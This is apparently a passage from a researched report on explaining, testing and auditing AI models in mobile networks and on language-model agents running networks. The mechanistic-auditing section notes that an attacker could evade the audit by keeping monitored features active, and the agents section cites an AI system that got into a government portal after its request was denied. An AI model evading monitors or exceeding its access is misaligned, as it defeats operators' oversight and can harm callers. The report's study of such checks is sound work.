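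The authority's version depends on comparing many calls, so nobody could write it from one decision, however well explained. The passenger's version is the easiest to slant. For example, "A building blocked the signal" would also be true but would leave out the operator's part. Since the passenger can't check this version, the authority should be able to compare it with the engineer's, whether or not the law gives the passenger a right to an explanation.

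Researchers are working on two ways to take the engineer's version beyond feature attribution. One is to explain behaviour over a longer period. Arana-Catania and colleagues favour reward machines, which divide a task into stages with a reward rule for each. An explanation could then show that an agent is holding back capacity because it has reached the stage of preparing for a busy period, whereas feature attribution could only list the latest measurements.

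The other is to look for causes across several programs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Graph*, describe an operator who sees an alert about poor service shortly after one program changed the priority of some traffic and another raised the transmit power of a cell. Either change might be responsible, or neither. Their system links policies, measurements, decisions and alerts in a graph, and at first marks a decision as a "candidate" cause of what followed. It then uses a model of the radio environment to estimate what would have happened without the decision. If that differs enough from what did happen, the system changes the link to a "cause". Its answers to the operator include the observed facts, the candidate explanations, the judgments that the radio model supports, and the evidence that remains unresolved.

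That last item is valuable because software that must always name a cause will sometimes name the wrong one. But the causes the system names are only as reliable as its radio model, which may not include the office block. The system also checks each decision separately. If two power increases were each enough to ruin the signal, the check could clear both, because the signal would still be ruined with either one removed.

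### Can an explanation be convincing and wrong?

All these explanations are produced after the decision, and the main objection is that they can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached it. An engineer who expects load to matter will readily accept an explanation that mentions load. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, warn that this can lead to misplaced confidence. They cite a case in which maps of the models' activity looked easy to interpret, yet the models relied too much on signal power and performed much worse under realistic conditions.

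*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ericsson's research arm, tested written explanations of an agent that tilts antennas up, down or not at all. The study turned each explanation into rules and used them to control the antennas in a simulator with seven base stations and 10,000 users. The best-performing rules earned a reward of 10.88, compared with 11.08 for the agent, but chose the same action as the agent only about 70% of the time. The rules that agreed with the agent most often, at 80%, earned 10.10. An explanation can therefore describe a good way to tilt antennas without describing how this agent does it.

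Putting explanations into plain language can introduce new errors. When Terra and colleagues asked three language models to put the agent's conditions into words, the models left out some of the information, so the researchers used a fixed template instead. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, had more success explaining a model that predicts errors on optical links. They gave a language model the SHAP values and figures for how pairs of inputs interact, which separate scores such as "load 6, signal 4" don't show. Two experts judged 97.5% of its explanations correct. They counted an explanation as correct if it matched the SHAP values, so an accurate summary of misleading values would also have passed.

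One reply to the objection is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Terra and colleagues point out that their rules could replace the agent with a loss of under 2% of its reward. AT&T has used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to configure base stations. In *Enhancing Accountability, Resilience, and Privacy of Intelligent Networks with XAI*, Senevirathna, Sandeepa and colleagues judged a tree-based model the most practical choice for classifying encrypted traffic, although neural networks scored higher. That model combines many trees, so it is simpler than a neural network but still hard to read at a glance. *BRAIN* (2026) proposes a network controller that is interpretable by design.

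Simple models don't suit every task. When Fiandrino and colleagues trained sets of decision trees to imitate their radio agents, the trees predicted the agents' actions only 19% to 59% of the time. A readable controller might still perform well by choosing different actions. The case for simple models is strongest for slow decisions that people will want to contest, such as disconnecting a subscriber, and weaker for sharing out capacity every few milliseconds.

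Another reply is to test whether explanations are faithful, usually by hiding the inputs they list as important and checking whether the output changes. In the handover example, hiding load cuts the score from 10 to 2 and hiding signal cuts it to 4, which fits the claim that load mattered more. The test needs care because hiding an input often means setting it to zero. Phones typically receive signals at around −100 dBm, so a raw value of 0 dBm would represent an unrealistically strong signal. Xiao and colleagues also recommend checking that the explanation stays much the same when the inputs change slightly. Inspecting a model's internal features can expose further problems, though this is closer to testing the model than to explaining a decision.

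Contrastive explanations seem the most useful kind for individual decisions. They explain why the outcome was B instead of A by identifying what would have changed it. With a threshold of 8, the phone would have stayed on cell A if either input had been at its usual level, so both were necessary, even though their Shapley shares were unequal. If the threshold had been 3, load alone would have been enough to cause the switch. An engineer can check such an explanation by rerunning the saved model with one input changed.

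Contrastive explanations can still mislead. Usually several changes would have reversed a decision, and an operator could choose to mention the one that suits it, such as a newer handset. Rerunning the model also shows only that the phone would have stayed on A, not whether the call would have survived there, which depends on the network.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

There appears to be no published study in which network staff or subscribers made better decisions because of an explanation. The closest is SIA, whose designers used it to improve their own video agent. Researchers more often evaluate the explanations than their effect on decisions. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025), for example, turned an agent's behaviour into logical statements and assessed their clarity without a user study. In the optical study, the two experts' average rating for usefulness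 rose from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5 when the language model also had the interaction figures. However, they were rating how well they understood the model, not using it to run a network.

Commercial claims are no better supported. Elisa Industriq's *AI Assistant for Telecom Operations* describes a service, already in use, that explains network anomalies in plain language. The company says the service shortens the time engineers need to assess anomalies, but it gives no measurements.

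An experiment outside telecommunications suggests that ratings of usefulness could be badly misleading. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pacman, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

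| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The last of these is a form of feature attribution, and it did no better than chance. The volunteers were often overconfident, and how well they said they understood an explanation was unrelated to how often they were right. Radio engineers might do better, because they know their networks better than the volunteers knew the agents, but they might also be quicker to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

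An operator could run a modest trial to test whether explanations help engineers recognise bad decisions. Engineers would review past decisions, some good and some bad, and say which ones they would have overridden. Half the engineers would see explanations and half would see only the usual measurements. The bad decisions matter most, because if the model were nearly always right, an explanation that made engineers more willing to accept every decision would look helpful.

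## How can a network's AI be checked before and after it is switched on?

An explanation usually concerns a decision a model has already made. An operator also has to decide whether to install the model and, later, whether to keep it. Most of the evidence for both choices comes from output testing, which compares the model's decisions with the right ones without examining how the model reached them.

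### Three tests of a model's output

In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) list the usual methods. Three of them form a natural sequence for something like a new handover model:

1. *Conformance testing.* Engineers give the model prepared scenarios in a laboratory and check that its outputs obey the technical specifications. A model that orders a transfer to a switched-off cell would fail.
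2. *Shadow mode.* The model receives live measurements, and engineers record its decisions without applying them. The existing software still runs the network.
3. *Gradual rollout.* The operator lets the model control a few cells, compares the results with those of the old software, and adds more cells if the results hold up.

An operator can also place a fixed filter after the model to reject any output that breaks the specifications.

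Conformance testing can show that a decision is permitted, but a permitted handover may still be a bad one. Shadow mode runs the model on real traffic without acting on its decisions, so when the model and the existing software disagree, nobody learns what would have happened if the network had followed the model. Only gradual rollout measures the model's effect on calls, but it exposes some callers to the model's mistakes.

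An operator also needs many calls to detect a small harm during rollout. Suppose the old software drops 1% of calls and the new model drops 1.1%. The operator would need about 163,000 calls with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rise affected only a group that makes one call in a hundred, the operator would need about 16 million calls with each version to collect enough from that group. A failure confined to one street corner would also barely change the citywide rate.

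### How a shortcut passes all three

Suppose most phones in cell A belong to bus passengers heading towards cell B, and B usually becomes the better cell about 40 seconds after a phone joins A. A model could learn to transfer phones to B after 40 seconds and ignore the signal.

If the laboratory scenarios come from recorded bus trips, this model passes the conformance test. It also agrees with the existing software in shadow mode and passes gradual rollout, because the buses are running normally. In all three tests, the shortcut gives the same answers as the proper rule. When roadworks later hold the buses at a red light, the model transfers every phone too early.

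Researchers have found shortcuts of this kind in software that classifies network traffic for security. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a model and then prunes the tree to a few branches that an expert can read. Trustee repeats this on different samples of the data and keeps the tree that agrees best with the others, so one odd sample is less likely to produce a misleading tree.

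One model examined with Trustee distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic, with a published accuracy close to 100%. Trustee's decision tree reproduced all of the model's decisions on the test data using only three of the 784 bytes in each sample.

The model relied most on byte 49, which held different things in the two groups because most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had. In most VPN samples, the byte was a code for the transport protocol, usually 6 or 17. In the others, it was part of the hardware address of a computer that had generated the traffic. The model was therefore largely detecting how researchers had made the recordings.

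Yet when Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes, the model scored the same, because it could use other shortcuts. Its score fell to roughly that of a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. So an explanation can match every decision in a test and still miss part of what the model depends on.

Another model detected Heartbleed attacks, which exploit a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. It scored perfectly in ordinary testing, although the test data contained as few as three examples of the attack. In all the recorded attacks, the attacker left the connection open. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection once the stolen data had arrived, and the model missed all 1,000.

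Trustee can help prove that a model takes a shortcut, but not that it takes none. An expert also has to interpret the tree it produces, since a short tree may just mean that the problem was easy.

### What later work found

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes using Trustee to decide what data to collect next. The first models relied on a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. On the researchers' university network, this counter had the same value for nearly all the computers that produced harmless traffic. After they collected new data, the models relied on another apparent shortcut, the initial window size in replies. After another round, the researchers found no obvious shortcut.

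Larger models have not removed the problem. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested recent classifiers of encrypted traffic on data divided first at random, then so that all the traffic started by one computer stayed on the same side. The scores below, out of 100, average the results for each kind of traffic. The first dataset is the VPN collection that the 2022 model used.

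| Dataset | Model | Random division | Computers kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN | YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| ISCXVPN | NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| USTC-TFC | YaTC | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7 | 75.4 |

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when all the addresses overlapped than when none did. When the team hid addresses and other identifiers from the models, the difference shrank to about 8 points. *ProtoTab* (2026) likewise cites reassessments in which controlling for such leaks reduced the accuracy of representative classifiers by more than 20 points. Addresses are poor evidence in a live network because many networks share or reassign them, as *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) points out.

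Yu and colleagues also measured how misleading it can be to hide inputs from a model that has already been trained. When they blanked out the addresses only at test time, YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points. When they blanked out the addresses during training as well, the loss almost disappeared, so most of it had come from the unfamiliar input and not from the missing information.

All these studies examine traffic classifiers, so they don't show how often handover or scheduling models rely on shortcuts. But operators test those models in much the same way.

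Output testing can tell a model that follows the rule from one that takes a shortcut if the test includes cases where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. The 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks were an output test, and they exposed the fault completely. Jiang and colleagues' claim that output testing cannot tell the two models apart is therefore too strong.

Ericsson recommends two tests of this sort. In an invariance test, engineers change something that shouldn't matter and check that the decision stays the same. For the bus model, they could vary the time since the phone joined the cell. In a directional expectation test, they change something that should matter, such as the strength of the neighbouring cell's signal, and check that the output changes in the expected direction. The bus model would fail both. Both tests work only if someone thinks of the right change. Jacobs and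 colleagues didn't think of closing the connection until Trustee's output had led them to inspect the recordings.

### The rule behind a handover

Jiang and colleagues propose looking inside the model as well, and comparing what they find with the written specifications. Their main example is a 3GPP rule called event A3, which identifies when a neighbouring cell has become sufficiently better than the current one. The 4G (LTE) version, reproduced in *Event A/Event B*, is:

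Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

The 5G version has the same structure, and RF Wireless World's *5G NR Event A1 A2 A3 A4 A5 A6* reproduces its definitions. Signal strengths are in dBm, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal, and the offsets are in decibels (dB).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mn | Measured signal of the neighbouring cell | −92 dBm |
| Ofn | Offset for the neighbour's frequency | 0 dB |
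| Ocn | Offset for that particular neighbour | 0 dB |
| Hys | Hysteresis, a margin against brief fluctuations | 1 dB |
| Mp | Measured signal of the current, or serving, cell | −97 dBm |
| Ofp | Offset for the serving cell's frequency | 0 dB |
| Ocp | Offset for the serving cell itself | 0 dB |
| Off | Extra margin required for this event | 3 dB |

The left side is −92 − 1 = −93, and the right side is −97 + 3 = −94. Because −93 is greater than −94, the condition holds. In other words, the neighbour has to be more than 4 dB stronger, and it is 5 dB stronger.

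The condition for leaving the event adds the hysteresis instead of subtracting it. If the serving cell stays at −97 dBm, the neighbour must rise above −93 dBm to start the event but fall below −95 dBm to end it. Operators can also use the offsets to steer phones towards particular cells. For example, setting Ocn to 3 dB for an uncrowded neighbour would make phones report it when its signal is 3 dB weaker.

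When the condition is met, the phone sends a report, and the network then prepares the handover, as RF Essentials' *mmWave & 5G* explains. Engineers tune the margins and a waiting time for each cell. If these are too low, phones switch back and forth between cells, and if they are too high, calls drop before the transfer.

### Auditing a model from the inside

Jiang and colleagues' method, *mechanistic auditing*, checks whether a language model represents a rule such as A3 internally and whether the model's decisions depend on that rule. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts these into a larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to.

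To find which of the model's features match each rule, engineers write the rule as a short program that returns true or false for any set of measurements. They then give the model many scenarios and record how active each feature is. A feature counts as aligned with A3, for example, if it is strongly active when A3 holds and weakly active when it does not. Engineers use a statistical test to guard against chance matches.

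A feature may accompany a decision without influencing it, so engineers remove the aligned features and see whether the decisions change. Removing many features damages almost any model, so they also run two controls. In the first, they remove the same number of randomly chosen features. In the second, they compare how removing the aligned features affects decisions that the rule governs with how it affects unrelated ones.

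*Audit each decision.* Once the model is running, a program checks whether each rule holds, whether its features are active, and whether the decision follows. When A3 holds, the possible verdicts are:

| | Model hands the phone over | Model keeps the phone where it is |
|---|---|---|
| A3 features active | Consistent | Routing failure: the model registered the condition but did not act on it |
| A3 features inactive | Shortcut, although the decision looks correct | Shortcut |

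A model would need to pass the first two steps before an operator installed it, and again after every update. The third step could run in monitoring or gating mode. In monitoring mode, the auditing program counts the flagged decisions and alerts the operator if their share gets too high. In gating mode, it blocks each flagged decision, and the network falls back on ordinary 3GPP logic. In an open radio network, the auditing program would be an xApp that runs beside the xApps it checks and could block their decisions but not make its own.

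### What happened when the researchers removed the handover features

The case study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 tasks built from LTE signalling recorded in field tests. Each task required the model to extract a measurement, compare several measurements, or reason over several steps. Jiang and colleagues used 500 tasks to adapt the model, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 for testing. Adaptation raised accuracy on the held-out tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%.

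The first step found features for 12 of the 15 concepts, including bands of signal strength, the A3 event and the handover procedure. The three concepts it missed described the setting of a task, such as the type of deployment, and did not determine the answer.

Finding such features says little about how good a model is. Across eight language models, the share of features that aligned with some concept stayed between 45% and 52%, even though two of the models answered fewer than one task in ten correctly. The evidence from removal is more informative:

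| Features removed | Tasks | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned features in the last layer | All held-out tasks | Fell from 59.2% to 4.2% |
| The same number of random features | All held-out tasks | Fell from 59.2% to 46.8% |
| The 58 handover features | Handover tasks | Fell from 96% to 0% |
| The 58 handover features | Other tasks | Fell by 8.5 points |
| 58 random features | Either group | Changed by less than 2 points |

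Removing the handover features did about 11 times as much damage to handover tasks as to other tasks. For three related concepts, including A3, the ratios were between about 5 and 13. On a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the ratio for handover was about 10.

This is good evidence that the model's handover answers depended on those features, but weaker evidence that the model had learned the handover rule. A fall to 0% could mean that the model lost the rule or that it could no longer produce any handover answer, for instance because the same features help it write the relevant words.

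A sharper test would keep the task's wording the same and lower the neighbour's signal from −92 to −94 dBm. In the worked example, A3 would no longer hold, so both the features and the decision should change.

Removing random features also leaves the model in an unfamiliar state, so the random controls partly answer the objection to removal tests that follows from the work of Yu and colleagues. But the controls match only the number of features removed. If the aligned features are active more often or more strongly than the random ones, removing them could do more harm for that reason alone.

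### What the audit has not been shown to do

The third step, the audit of individual decisions, remains untested. Removing features imitates a shortcut because it makes the model answer with those features inactive. But Jiang and colleagues did not run the audit on a stream of decisions and count how many shortcuts it caught or how many sound decisions it flagged. They suggest testing the audit on two models, one built to take a known shortcut and the other to follow the rule.

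Jiang and colleagues note that nobody has measured how often a flagged decision is wrong, or how much delay gating would add on a real platform. Without the first figure, an operator can't tell whether real faults would be lost among false alerts.

The main results come from one small model in a single run, and 59.2% accuracy is far too low for controlling a network. The study used recorded data and evaluated each answer separately, but in a live network, one handover changes the measurements used to decide the next one.

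The method also covers only language models. Jiang and colleagues say that the regression, tree-based and reinforcement-learning functions common in radio networks cannot be decomposed in this way. If so, the method could not audit most of the AI that operators now use to manage radio capacity and antennas. It could become more useful as operators adopt network agents, which are built on language models.

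Even a perfect audit would check only whether a model follows the rule, not whether it makes a good decision. In the invented example of the bus passenger's dropped call, cell B could easily have met the A3 condition just before the office block cut off its signal. The audit would have recorded a consistent decision, and the call would still have dropped. A better model might have learned to predict the signal loss and kept the phone on cell A. The audit would have recorded that as a routing failure, and gating would have overruled it.

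Strict gating could therefore remove much of the benefit of a learned model. Jiang and colleagues accept that the operator loses the model's gain whenever there is a false alarm, but they call gating safe because the fallback complies with the standard. A compliant fallback can still move a caller's phone to the wrong cell. Monitoring without blocking seems the better starting point, at least until the rules cover legitimate exceptions.

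An attacker who knew which features the audit checks could also evade it by keeping those features active while making the model decide on some other basis. Repeating the removal test on recent traffic might expose this, but nobody has measured how well that works.

### Monitoring a model after launch

A model that passes every test can still get worse as new buildings, handsets and user habits make live conditions less like its training data. Engineers call this *model drift*.

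*Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* (Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for managing models from training to retirement, designed by REASON, a project funded by the UK government. One component catalogues models and their versions and installs them. Another assesses their performance, robustness and explanations. A third uses probes in the network to collect data on running models, such as accuracy, delay and computing load. Engineers can also test a model in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, without risking real calls.

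The demonstration was a simulation with 10 to 30 devices sharing 5G, Wi-Fi and LiFi (which sends data by light). A small neural network had to identify which of only two applications was generating traffic, and it was right 99% of the time.

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues then applied formal verification, which calculates how far a model's output could move if its inputs changed by a limited amount. They could prove for only about half of the correct predictions that a small disturbance would leave the answer unchanged. The rest may also be stable, because the method uses cautious bounds and can fail to prove something true. Still, an operator who saw only the 99% figure would not know that about half of the correct predictions lacked this proof.

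Feature attribution showed that the amount of data sent over Wi-Fi influenced the model most. The paper explains that the simulation's rules for steering traffic favoured Wi-Fi, which made Wi-Fi use a good indicator of the application, and presents this as a useful insight. It may also be a shortcut, because the indicator might stop working if an operator steered traffic differently.

The demonstration's reported results don't cover drift, and the project's early monitoring work focused on the computing resources that models need. Measuring whether decisions remain correct is harder, and the difficulty depends on the task. A network can soon detect whether a call survived a handover, but the operator has to sample blocked calls to find out how many were legitimate.

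Ericsson describes how it checked an agent that switches antennas on and off to save energy, both before and after launch. Before installing the agent in a customer's network, engineers used feature attribution to check that it based its decisions on sensible measurements. Afterwards, they used written summaries of its behaviour, such as the conditions in which it switched an antenna on, to check that it was acting as expected. Ericsson says this established the customer's trust, but gives no figures for errors found or prevented. It also advises developers to keep training data where possible, so that investigators can examine it after an incident.

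3GPP has standardised many of the management functions that such checks need. Its specification, published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), has sections on testing models, trying them in an emulated environment, evaluating them in live use and controlling updates. Another covers a history of a model's outputs and their context, which an engineer would need to reconstruct a disputed decision. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025) gives the sequence as training, testing, emulation, deployment and live use.

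The specification lets users of these functions choose the performance indicators for a test. Two operators could therefore both follow it but measure different things, without either comparing rural and urban callers.

3GPP's *pCR TR 28.908 Evaluation for AIML trustworthiness*, a draft contribution to one study, said that trustworthiness requirements for training, testing and live use may vary with the risk of the application. A later draft study, from 3GPP (2024), had a section on explaining individual decisions. Such studies explore possible requirements and do not bind operators.

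### Evidence about a company's procedures

Some schemes assess documents or organisations instead of a model's behaviour. The scanner that Sen and colleagues built to check a system's code and documentation is partly of this kind. It gives a percentage for each principle, such as transparency or accountability:

score = (total weight of the requirements met ÷ total weight of all requirements) × 100

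Experts give each requirement a weight between 0 and 1. If three requirements have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the system meets the first two, it scores 75%.

A handover model that fails 40% of the time would meet the requirement for performance figures as long as that rate is documented. India's voluntary fairness standard, by contrast, tests a model's results against thresholds.

The scanner's answers were not very reliable either. On small public projects, they matched the researchers' own answers between 66% and 90% of the time. In a separate reading comprehension test, the language model behind the answers was right 51% to 56% of the time with the chosen prompt, and it recognised only 22% to 36% of the cases where the correct answer was yes. Current language models would do far better, but the score would still mostly measure a project's documentation.

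Other schemes assess the whole company. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, published a responsible-AI roadmap in 2024 that operators use to rate their own progress. A candid self-assessment can reveal that nobody is responsible for retesting models after an update. But operators have an interest in rating themselves well, and the rating doesn't measure any particular model.

An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate is stronger evidence than a self-assessment because someone else has checked the procedures, but it does not show that a scheduler is fair or that a spam filter is accurate.

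The difference becomes clear if each kind of evidence is applied to the invented model that transfers phones after 40 seconds:

| Evidence | What it concerns | Would it reveal the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | The model's results in selected cells | Only if buses are delayed during the trial |
| Directional expectation test | The model's response to a chosen change | Yes, if engineers vary the signal |
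| Mechanistic audit | The model's internal features | Possibly, but only if it is a language model |
| Live monitoring | The model's results in current conditions | After calls start to drop, if engineers look at each cell separately |
| Documentation score | Code and documents | Probably not |
| Self-assessment or certificate | The company's procedures | No, but good procedures make it more likely that someone investigates the dropped calls |

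Procedures matter most when a model changes often. If an operator updates its handover model every month, tests of the March version are only weak evidence about the April version, but a reliable procedure for retesting applies to both. However, a procedure won't catch a fault that its tests miss, so a company could repeat the same recorded bus trips every month and approve the shortcut each time.

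An auditor can connect the two kinds of evidence by picking a recent update and asking for its test results, broken down by area and handset. The auditor could then ask who approved the update, what result would have stopped it, and what the company did the last time a model failed.

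## What changes when language-model agents operate the network?

A network agent is a language-model system that interprets instructions and takes actions to operate a network. It may change settings many times a night, often in combinations that nobody has tested, whereas an operator that updates its handover model once a month can test each version before using it. The agent also receives instructions in ordinary sentences, which are easier to misread than a numerical target.

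### From a sentence to a switched-off cell

Suppose an engineer types, "Save energy at night without harming emergency calls." Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *6G Needs Agents*, describe the stages between an instruction like this and a change in the network. With invented details, they might run as follows:

1. *Interpretation.* The agent turns the sentence into a structured goal: from midnight to 5 a.m., use less power, keep a usable signal everywhere that has one now, and keep every active cell below 60% load. The engineer reads this version and approves it.
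2. *Division into tasks.* The agent plans to forecast tonight's traffic, find cells whose area other cells also cover, choose which to switch off, and decide when to switch them back on. Nobody approves the plan.
3. *Tool calls.* The agent requests the forecast from one program and a coverage map from another, then tries the plan in a digital twin. These calls change nothing in the real network, so they need no approval.
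4. *Configuration.* The agent asks an rApp to switch off 12 cells. Separate software checks the request against fixed limits, such as a ban on switching off the only cell that covers a hospital. A person approves the change if the operator classes it as critical. Otherwise it takes effect at once.
5. *Checking.* Monitoring software compares load, coverage and dropped calls with the plan, and switches the cells back on if any figure crosses its limit. Nobody approves the reversal, because waiting for a person would prolong the harm.

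The separate software matters because a limit written only in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it. *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) argues that an unconstrained language model should not change a network's configuration directly, because its actions may be infeasible or unsafe. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) mentions Confucius, a system already in production that passes agents' actions through validated intermediate forms instead of raw configuration. Access controls also have to be sound. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, cites an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied.

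Interpretation is probably the most dangerous stage. The agent could have read "without harming emergency calls" as "keep the completion rate of emergency calls at its usual level". A rural cell may carry only one nighttime emergency call in several months, so switching it off would hardly change the rate. In many countries, a phone with no signal from its own operator can make an emergency call over a rival's network, and those callers don't appear in the rival's subscriber records. The later checks would all use the same mistaken goal, so the plan would pass them. An engineer might notice the mistake by reading the restated goal, but is unlikely to notice it from the list of 12 cells alone.

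### What operators let agents do

According to Pearce, operators are deploying agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, but letting agents carry out decisions without people is a longer-term ambition. Deutsche Telekom already goes further with RAN Guardian, a system built with Google's Gemini models that prepares the network for crowds at public events. One agent searches websites and social media for upcoming events, another assesses nearby antennas and recommends measures, and a third carries out the measures and documents them.

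RAN Guardian "autonomously triggered" more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in the month after its launch in November 2025, according to Geelen in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company does not say whether an engineer had to confirm any of these actions, how many helped, or how many it had to reverse. Its claims about speed vary. At launch, Geelen wrote that work that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. A few months later, the company said the time had fallen from hours to around a minute.

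Deutsche Telekom wants to extend agents across its whole network while keeping human approval for critical changes, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. How much that approval protects callers depends on which changes the company counts as critical. Its planned system, MINDR, would diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks. As of March 2026, the first production releases were planned for later that year.

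Other operators describe plans more than current practice. Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange expects agents to move from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within defined boundaries, and eventually to coordinating work across the network (RCR Wireless News, *The Agentic Network*, 2026). The Australian operator Telstra is working with Ericsson towards systems that can plan, validate and execute changes (RCR Wireless News, *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center*, 2026).

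### How well do agents do telecom work?

Diagnosis is still hard for agents. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 234 troubleshooting tasks based on real maintenance cases. The agents had to identify the faulty device and component and the cause of the fault in 126 tasks, and reconstruct traffic's path through the network in the other 108. They issued diagnostic commands and received outputs recorded from several manufacturers' equipment.

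| | Root cause correct | Path correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |

On 19 tasks, Codex found the root cause 74% of the time when a command could reveal it directly, but only 37% of the time when it had to infer the cause from other outputs. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. The benchmark tests only diagnosis, since the agents could not repair anything.

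Ferrag and colleagues tested much smaller models that an operator could run on its own hardware. They used 3,722 multiple-choice questions covering 30 kinds of decision, such as whether a goal is feasible or how to resolve a conflict between goals. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Correct answers | Time for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B (8-bit version) | 77.4% | 0.43 s |
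| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.1% | 32.5 s |
| RNJ-1-8B | 70.0% | 0.50 s |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 66.2% | 5.8 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.7% | 0.24 s |
| SmolLM2-135M | 22.4% | 0.12 s |

These times are for single-letter answers. At the speed Ferrag and colleagues measured for LFM2, a plan of 500 tokens (word fragments) would take about four seconds, too long for an xApp. Language models therefore suit slower work, such as planning which cells to switch off overnight. Ferrag and colleagues likewise leave fast radio control to conventional software.

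They also measured how often at least one of five attempts was right on selected tasks, and took Nemotron's 88.3% as a sign of robustness. But five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, and an operator can't try five configurations on live callers to find one that works. Choosing an answer from a list is also easier than producing a safe configuration, so we can learn little from these results about whether these models could run a network.

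The mobile operators' association GSMA has spent two years testing models on telecom tasks. Its director of AI technologies, Louis Powell, warns that the biggest models still don't really understand telecoms, according to Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers*. GSMA found in an earlier round of tests that the models were better at language than at the structured reasoning that configuration needs. AT&T's OTel 2.0, a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B trained further on 400 billion telecom-specific tokens, now tops GSMA's leaderboard, according to Powell in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live*. GSMA promotes open telecom models, so it has an interest in showing that general ones fall short.

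### Twenty steps at 99%

A plan for switching off cells may involve 20 steps. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, all 20 steps succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so a plan run every night would include an error on nearly one night in five.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *NetConfArena*, where agents configured emulated networks with several devices and hidden tests checked how each network behaved. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed an average of 96.1% of the checks per task but passed every check in only 85.2% of the 480 tasks.

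Real steps are not independent. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, all 20 could succeed on as few as 80% of nights, if errors never coincide, or as many as 99%, if one misreading ruins the whole job and errors always occur together. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case for the number of bad nights. However, when errors cluster, each bad night is worse, since the agent may choose all 12 cells wrongly instead of one.

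The benchmark shows how much it can matter whether failed checks are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. When Liu and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average share of checks passed rose only from 91.4% to 93.3%, but the share of tasks with no failed check rose from 65.6% to 79.4% because the remaining failures fell in fewer tasks.

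Checks can improve the success rate considerably. Suppose the agent checks each step and catches 90% of errors in time to correct them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and all 20 steps succeed about 98% of the time. But a check can't catch an error that comes from the same misunderstanding as the check itself. If half the errors are like this and checks catch 90% of the rest, 0.55% of steps still go wrong, and the chance that all 20 succeed is only about 90%.

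The DeepSeek agents spent more than half their actions on validation, and the best one was right about 96% of the time when it declared a job finished. An agent using the smaller Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was right only about half the time. Liu and colleagues warn that a configuration can pass all their tests and still have side effects, such as breaking a connection outside the task. An operator should therefore have independent software test the network, including parts the agent had no reason to change.

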